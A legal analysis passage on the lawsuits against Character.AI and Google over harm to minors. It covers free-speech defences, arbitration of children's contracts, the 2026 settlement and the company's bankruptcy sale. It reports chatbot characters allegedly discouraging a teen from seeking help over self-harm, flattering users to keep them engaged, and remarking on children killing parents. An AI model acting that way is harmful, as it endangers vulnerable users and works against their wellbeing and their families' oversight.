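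The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked Conway in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court consider the question immediately. It argued that early rulings on a new technology shape later ones and that uncertainty discourages speech. Without permission, the company would have to wait until the case ended to appeal. In a separate summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE argues that the First Amendment must protect AI output like expression made with any other tool. The think tank AEI similarly objected that Garcia's claims, whatever she called them, were about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, and that the Supreme Court had already protected video games, which also use characters and dialogue.

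FIRE's concern applies beyond companion apps. If chatbot output were not speech, a state could try to ban chatbots from criticising its governor, and a First Amendment challenge might fail. The tool comparison fits a user writing a story with a chatbot better than it fits a bot answering a distressed child, where nobody chose the words. But the companies relied on the rights of listeners, which do not obviously depend on who chose the words. Even a ruling for the companies might not have ended every claim, because the Supreme Court has long allowed states to restrict minors' access to sexual material.

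Section 230 covers only content that comes from others, so the Texas lawyers call Character.AI itself an "information content provider". This makes the plaintiffs' position on speech more awkward, because if the chatbot's words are the company's own, the company can more easily call them its speech. Garcia also argued that Section 230 did not apply, according to the ABA Journal. Conway did not discuss the law, so her order gave the other families no guidance on Section 230.

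### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make it responsible. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Google told the court it had "no role" in Sewell's suicide. Sheila Leunig, a lawyer interviewed for the article, said Garcia would have to show that Google was running Character.AI and making the business decisions that led to the death.

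Conway accepted two less demanding theories. The first treated Google as the maker of a component, like a supplier of car parts. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. If true, that could mean Google had substantially helped build a defective product. The app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough on its own.

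The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge. Conway found it plausible that Google had this knowledge, because its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model the founders worked on before they left Google. In 2023, the Supreme Court had found that Twitter's service, which it offered to everyone, including the terrorist group ISIS, was insufficient for liability. Conway distinguished Google's help because Google provided its computing services only to sophisticated customers and had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies.

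The Texas complaint makes nearly the same allegations, but proving them would have been harder than making them. Even if Google knew the risks of LaMDA in 2021, that would not show that it knew what Character.AI was doing to children in 2023. The public cloud partnership shows that Google provided help, but not that it influenced the design. Internal emails or engineering records might have shown that it did.

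Shazeer and De Freitas, who lived in California, argued that the Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's jurisdiction statute nor the Constitution's due process clause gave it that power directly. She argued instead that the company was their "alter ego", a mere extension of the two men, so the court's power over the company also covered them. Conway kept them in the case for the time being, but gave Garcia time to gather evidence on the point and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. The Texas lawyers allege that both men designed the app, or oversaw its design, intending to promote it to Texans. The founders could have disputed this in the same way.

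Garcia had dropped Alphabet from her case by the time of the ruling. The September 2025 suits nevertheless named it again.

### How Conway's distinction would apply to J.F.

J.F.'s case shows how hard it can be to separate an app from what it expresses. The missing age check is the clearest app defect, and Conway listed it in Garcia. But J.F. was 15 and the app accepted 12-year-olds, so an accurate check would have protected him only if the company had also barred teenagers or given them a safer version. A check alone might have kept out B.R., who was nine.

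The complaint about the lack of a crisis response is also mainly about the app, rather than what its characters said. J.F.'s lawyers say that when he wrote about self-harm, nothing in the system overrode the character and directed him to help. A defendant could reply that this is still a complaint about what the app should have said. But a court could require a standard crisis notice without judging any idea a character had expressed.

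The message about children who kill their parents is much closer to pure expression. J.F.'s lawyers try to treat it as a design defect by blaming the training data and the choices that made the characters agree with users to keep them engaged. Conway's reasoning gives them some support, since she wrote that Sewell's harmful chats "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But every reply a chatbot gives is possible only because of its design. If that were enough to make a reply a design defect, the exception for ideas would protect almost nothing, and AEI's objection would be hard to answer.

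### Proving that the app caused the harm

Conway did not decide whether the chatbots had harmed Sewell. A jury in any of the later cases would have had to decide from the evidence whether they had harmed the children in that case. The Texas lawyers argue that the app's role is evident from the children's conversations and from their decline after they began using it. They also say its design was "a substantial factor", so they would not have had to prove that it was the only cause.

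The before-and-after account can show that J.F.'s worst problems began after he downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, but not how he would have fared without the app. He had already struggled at school, and homeschooling may have reduced his contact with other teenagers. Anxiety and depression often begin in the mid-teens. He may also have turned to chatbots because he was already becoming unwell, in which case the app did not start his decline but could have worsened it.

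His parents reconstructed the timeline after they found the app that November, when they already suspected it had harmed him. They believed he did not use social media, but he had hidden Character.AI from them for months and could have hidden other apps. His need for residential care almost two years later could equally reflect lasting damage from the chats or an illness with other causes.

Chats can link the app to particular decisions. J.F.'s exchange about showing his parents his injuries is much better evidence that the app discouraged him from seeking help than that it caused his depression. Comparing complete, dated logs with his medical records could have strengthened or weakened either link. The complaint quotes no chats for B.R., leaving only the sequence of events and her mother's account as evidence.

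In the Peralta case, a defendant would probably have pointed to Juliana's existing anxiety, her trouble with friends, and online forums about "shifting". Futurism found a Reddit comment from 2019, three years before Character.AI went online, that gave "I will shift" as an example of an affirmation. Her parents could have replied that these troubles made her more vulnerable and the missing crisis response more serious. They would still have had to persuade a jury that a warning or referral would probably have changed what happened.

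Nina attempted suicide soon after her mother blocked the app, and her letter mentioned the bots. These facts connect the attempt to Character.AI more directly than a gradual decline would, but they don't show how much of her distress came from the app's design and how much from other difficulties that had made the bots so important to her.

Defendants might also blame the parents. Anthony May, founder of the legal company Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise their children's devices, and that closer supervision would have been appropriate once it was clear Juliana needed help. J.F.'s and T.S.'s parents can partly answer this argument by pointing to the controls they had set.

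## How the cases were coordinated, arbitrated and settled

The families' suits shared a lead law firm, the same defendants and much of their wording, but no single court handled them together, and each had its own docket. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* covers only T.S.'s suit, and Law360 has separate pages for the Peralta and New York cases.

A federal judge can consolidate related cases within one district, and a national panel can send cases from several districts to one judge for the stages before trial, which is known as multidistrict litigation. Published accounts of these suits mention no request for either. The two Colorado cases were the most likely candidates for consolidation, because the lawyers filed them on the same day and they have consecutive case numbers. But with only five cases and one lead firm, the lawyers could coordinate most of the work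 themselves.

The Texas lawyers distanced their case from an existing multidistrict litigation over social media's effects on young people. They wrote in their complaint that Character.AI is not a social media product and does not work through "the exchange of third-party content". That wording also supported their argument that Section 230 did not protect the company.

The cases moved differently because they were in separate courts. The Texas judge sent both families' claims to arbitration in April 2025, a month before Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in open court.

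### The terms J.F. accepted

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury, usually because a contract requires it. On 10 March 2025, Character Technologies asked the Texas court to send the families to arbitration. A.F., J.F.'s mother, attached the company's motion to her Senate testimony.

According to the motion, J.F. created his account on 1 July 2023, when he was 15. He had to tick a box to agree to the terms of service, which the sign-up page linked to. He gave a false name and used an Apple privacy feature to hide his email address. B.R. created an account on 19 August 2024 without giving a name. Her sign-up page said that anyone who signed up accepted the terms.

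Both versions of the terms required users to settle almost any dispute with the company through individual arbitration under the streamlined rules of JAMS, a private arbitration provider. Users gave up the right to a jury trial and could not join a class action. Under the terms, "All issues are for the arbitrator to decide", including whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. This provision, known as a delegation clause, became the central issue in the Texas dispute.

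The account dates don't match the complaint, which says that J.F. downloaded the app in about April 2023 and that B.R. used it for almost two years before October 2024. The company said it did not launch its mobile app until 23 May 2023. It suggested that the children might have used the service before they registered, or had other accounts. The difference matters for J.F.'s claim that the app caused his decline. A July start would fit the complaint's statement that he thrived at home until around that summer, but would not explain any earlier change.

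### Who decides whether a child's contract binds

A minor can cancel most contracts, which lawyers call disaffirmance. The Texas parents used their complaint to disaffirm "any and all" agreements their children might have made with the company. They also said that they had never accepted the terms themselves and that any such agreement was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

Character Technologies replied that a judge could not consider the cancellation. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court decides whether the parties formed an agreement. If they did, and the agreement contains a delegation clause, the arbitrator decides whether the agreement is valid, unless one side specifically challenges the delegation clause. A minor's contract exists until the minor cancels it, so the company argued that youth is a defence to an existing contract and is for the arbitrator to decide.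 It cited appeals courts in two other regions that had reached the same conclusion. It also cited a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, that treated mental incapacity the same way.

This can look circular, because a child has to arbitrate under a contract to show that it doesn't bind him. The Texas parents had cancelled the whole contract at once, and a family could object that doing so cancels the delegation clause too. Courts that side with the companies treat that clause as a separate agreement, which stands until someone challenges it specifically.

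In case the judge did consider the cancellation, the company also argued that minors cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations, and that both children wanted to go on using the app. It quoted the complaint's statements that J.F. would return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets" and that B.R. sought it out at every opportunity. The families' lawyers had included these statements as signs of dependence. The company also reported that someone had accessed B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the families sued. It did not say who in its motion, and it could have been a parent or lawyer saving her chats.

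MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reported on 23 April that Magistrate Judge Roy Payne had granted requests by Character Technologies, its founders and Google to arbitrate the claims. His brief order referred only to reasons he had given orally, so it does not show which of the company's arguments persuaded him.

Five months later, a court in the same federal district reached the opposite result in *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a personal injury suit involving a camera drone. According to *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025), a law firm's monthly review of arbitration rulings, the family had bought the drone, but only the son, a minor, had downloaded its app and clicked to accept the terms. On 30 September 2025 the court held that he had "validly disaffirmed" any arbitration agreement and refused to send the case to arbitration. It added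 that a contract he had cancelled could not bind people who had never signed it.

The two rulings may be compatible. Volker does not mention a delegation clause in the drone app's terms, and without one the judge would have been the right person to decide whether the boy could cancel. If the terms had one, the rulings are hard to reconcile, though neither would have bound the other judge. Families in that district thus had a recent decision in their favour, but a company with a clause like Character.AI's could still argue that the decision did not apply.

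### The Texas arbitration

A.F. told the Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that limited its liability to $100. The company's motion does not mention the limit, but it had no need to, because it concerned only who should hear the claims. California law, which governed the terms, does not let a company limit its liability for injuries it causes wilfully, so the family could have challenged the limit even if the rest of the contract were upheld.

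She also said the company had made clear that if the family did not agree to arbitrate, they "would be stuck in appeals for years". The motion partly supports this, because it asked the court to pause the case during any appeal if the company lost. The Supreme Court had held in 2023 that trial courts must grant such a pause.

A.F. said that after the family filed for arbitration to have the contract cancelled, the company refused to take part. She also said it compelled J.F. to answer its lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition while he was living in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. These allegations are hard to reconcile. The lawsuit was on hold, so the deposition was presumably part of the arbitration, in which case the company must have participated at some point. A.F. did not explain the sequence in her statement, and the company's account is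 not public.

By 1 October 2025, one of the two Texas families had won a partial award, an arbitrator's decision on some of the issues. The family had asked the court to restart its case, according to Mealey's report *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). Later that month, Judge Payne restarted the case for one child. The arbitrator had found that this child's claims fell outside the arbitration provision, according to Mealey's report *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

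Neither report names the child, but J.F. is the more likely of the two, because his mother had described an arbitration over the contract only two weeks before the family reported the award. The reports also don't make clear why the arbitrator ruled against the company. The arbitrator may have accepted that the child had cancelled the contract, or may have decided that the clause did not cover claims of this kind. The company had insisted that an arbitrator decide the question, which delayed the family's case by about six months. The other family's claims remained on hold.

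### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in late October 2025, days after the Texas ruling. The Texas lawyers had listed limiting the app to adults as one of the safer designs, and the ban partly did this without a court order. There is no evidence that the ruling prompted the announcement.

The ban affected many users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), citing a court filing by state attorneys general, reports that people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these, about a tenth, gave an age under 18. The true share was probably higher, since according to the states, the company did not check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025 and probably classed many minors as adults.

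The states mainly objected that the ban protected only minors whom the company correctly identified, and that users could get around it. The ban also did not cover a feature called Stories. Because the ban was voluntary, the company or a future owner could drop it.

### The settlement and its approval

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had reached a settlement in principle through a mediator, meaning that they had agreed on the outline of a deal but had not yet signed final contracts. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) reported that the settlement covered parents in Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas, and that the parties had asked the district courts to pause their cases. Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the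 parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Character Technologies issued a joint statement with the families' lawyers. The court files do not disclose the terms, so it is unknown how much the families received or how the companies divided the cost.

The final papers took nine months, partly because some of the claimants were children. Courts generally have to approve a child's settlement because a promise to drop a claim is a contract, and a child could cancel it later. J.F.'s mother could reject the terms of service for the same reason. A company that paid without approval could face the same claim again when the child turned 18.

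Approval also protects the child from the adults' conflicts of interest. Parents may have losses of their own to recover, and lawyers usually take a percentage of the money. A judge therefore checks whether the amount is fair, what the lawyers will receive and who will hold the child's share until adulthood. Judging by the ages in the complaint and his mother's testimony, J.F. had turned 18 by the January agreement, so his age alone may not have required approval. B.R., T.S. and Nina were still minors.

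MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported on 31 July that the companies had signed agreements in Colorado and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement". The minor is almost certainly T.S., the only living child in the two Colorado cases.

The fullest account of what followed is Moen's (2026) *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website. It draws on the notice that ended the New York case. In that notice, Nina's mother described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved the global settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved each individual settlement on 11 October. The notice does not explain the two stages, but in settlements with many claimants, the parties often agree on an overall arrangement first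 and then have a neutral person review each share.

Levine reported further lawsuits without naming them, but the phrase "numerous claimants" is better evidence that other families brought claims. Some may have settled without suing, which would explain why their cases are hard to find.

The cases then ended in dismissals with prejudice, which bar the plaintiffs from filing the same claims again. Garcia's notice of 15 October said the parties had received "all required court approvals". The Texas case ended on 21 October at the parties' joint request.

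| Case | Before the settlement | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Most claims allowed to proceed, May 2025 | Dismissed with prejudice, 15 October 2026 |
| The Texas case | Sent to arbitration, April 2025; one child's claims returned to court, October 2025 | Dismissed with prejudice, 21 October 2026 |
| The Peralta case | Pending | Dismissed with prejudice, October 2026 |
| The second Colorado case (T.S.) | Pending | Settlement signed by 31 July 2026; dismissal unconfirmed |
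| The New York case | Pending | Dismissed with prejudice, October 2026 |

Moen counts four dismissed suits: Garcia's, the Texas case, the Peralta case and the New York case. T.S.'s case, which Moen does not include, may have ended at about the same time, since the referee reportedly approved every individual settlement on 11 October. But the July report that her family had signed an agreement is firmer evidence.

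### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, the day after the referee's approvals. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell the business and would shut the app down if no suitable buyer appeared. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the families' settlement.

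A filing the next day linked the bankruptcy more directly to lawsuits. It said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to the company's shortage of cash, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). "Potential" suggests claims the company still feared, rather than the settlement it had already made. The cost of the business was probably a larger problem. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed its failure on high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also describes the company's heavy cash spending.

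The dates suggest that the parties may have wanted the approvals in place before the bankruptcy. The court's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to an agreement the company had made with Disney on 18 September, so the company was already preparing for a sale. A family still waiting for the company's payment on 12 October would have become another creditor. But no source reports that the bankruptcy determined the settlement's timetable, or that the settlement caused the bankruptcy. Google was also a party to the settlement and was not bankrupt, so some of the money may have been safe anyway.

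Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with the company's unresolved safety and privacy problems. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states had begun investigating after a wrongful death suit in 2024, evidently Garcia's. They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt.

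Bot Mutiny lists the conditions the states wanted a buyer to accept. Several resemble the Texas families' demands, including real age checks, restrictions on minors' chats, crisis safeguards and an end to characters that pose as therapists or doctors. The states also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and a ban on training models on chats in ways users had not agreed to. The filing was a warning, not a formal objection, and did not bind the company. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported on 6 November that the draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions. The bankruptcy court could still add such terms to its order approving a sale.

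Character.AI announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The court set a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

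The Texas families had asked a court to consider ordering the deletion of models built with children's data. The company was now selling its models with the app. It said no accounts or data from users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs, but that promise may not cover minors the company had mistaken for adults, or what the models had already learned from children's chats.

### Families who had not settled

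Moen writes that one settlement included "most" of the other family suits, so some may remain outside it. The bankruptcy would leave a family that had not settled in a much weaker position. The filing automatically paused lawsuits against Character Technologies. The family would have to submit a claim to the bankruptcy court by a deadline and would usually rank behind creditors with loans secured by the company's assets. The two bids include about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debt even before bankruptcy costs are deducted, so the family might recover only a fraction of what it was owed.

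A family would also struggle to hold the new owner responsible for past harm. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allowed. Objections were due by 18 November, and many parents may not have known by then that their child had used the app. States often pause the time limit for a child's injury claim until the child turns 18, but bankruptcy deadlines generally aren't paused for children. A family that received no proper notice could argue that the sale order did not bind it.

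Google and the founders did not file for bankruptcy, so a family could still sue them. In the 2024 case of the drug maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release other parties from victims' claims without the victims' consent. But a claim against Google would rest on the component and aiding-and-abetting theories from Garcia, which are harder to prove than a claim against the company that ran the app.

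Such a family would also need the chats. The company has said it will not transfer minors' accounts to Smirks and Pangs, but did not say in its announcement whether it will keep or delete them. Deleting them would protect children's privacy, as the states wanted, but could destroy the best evidence of what the bots told the children. The company said in October that users could still export their data, so a parent with access to a child's account could save a copy while the service was running.
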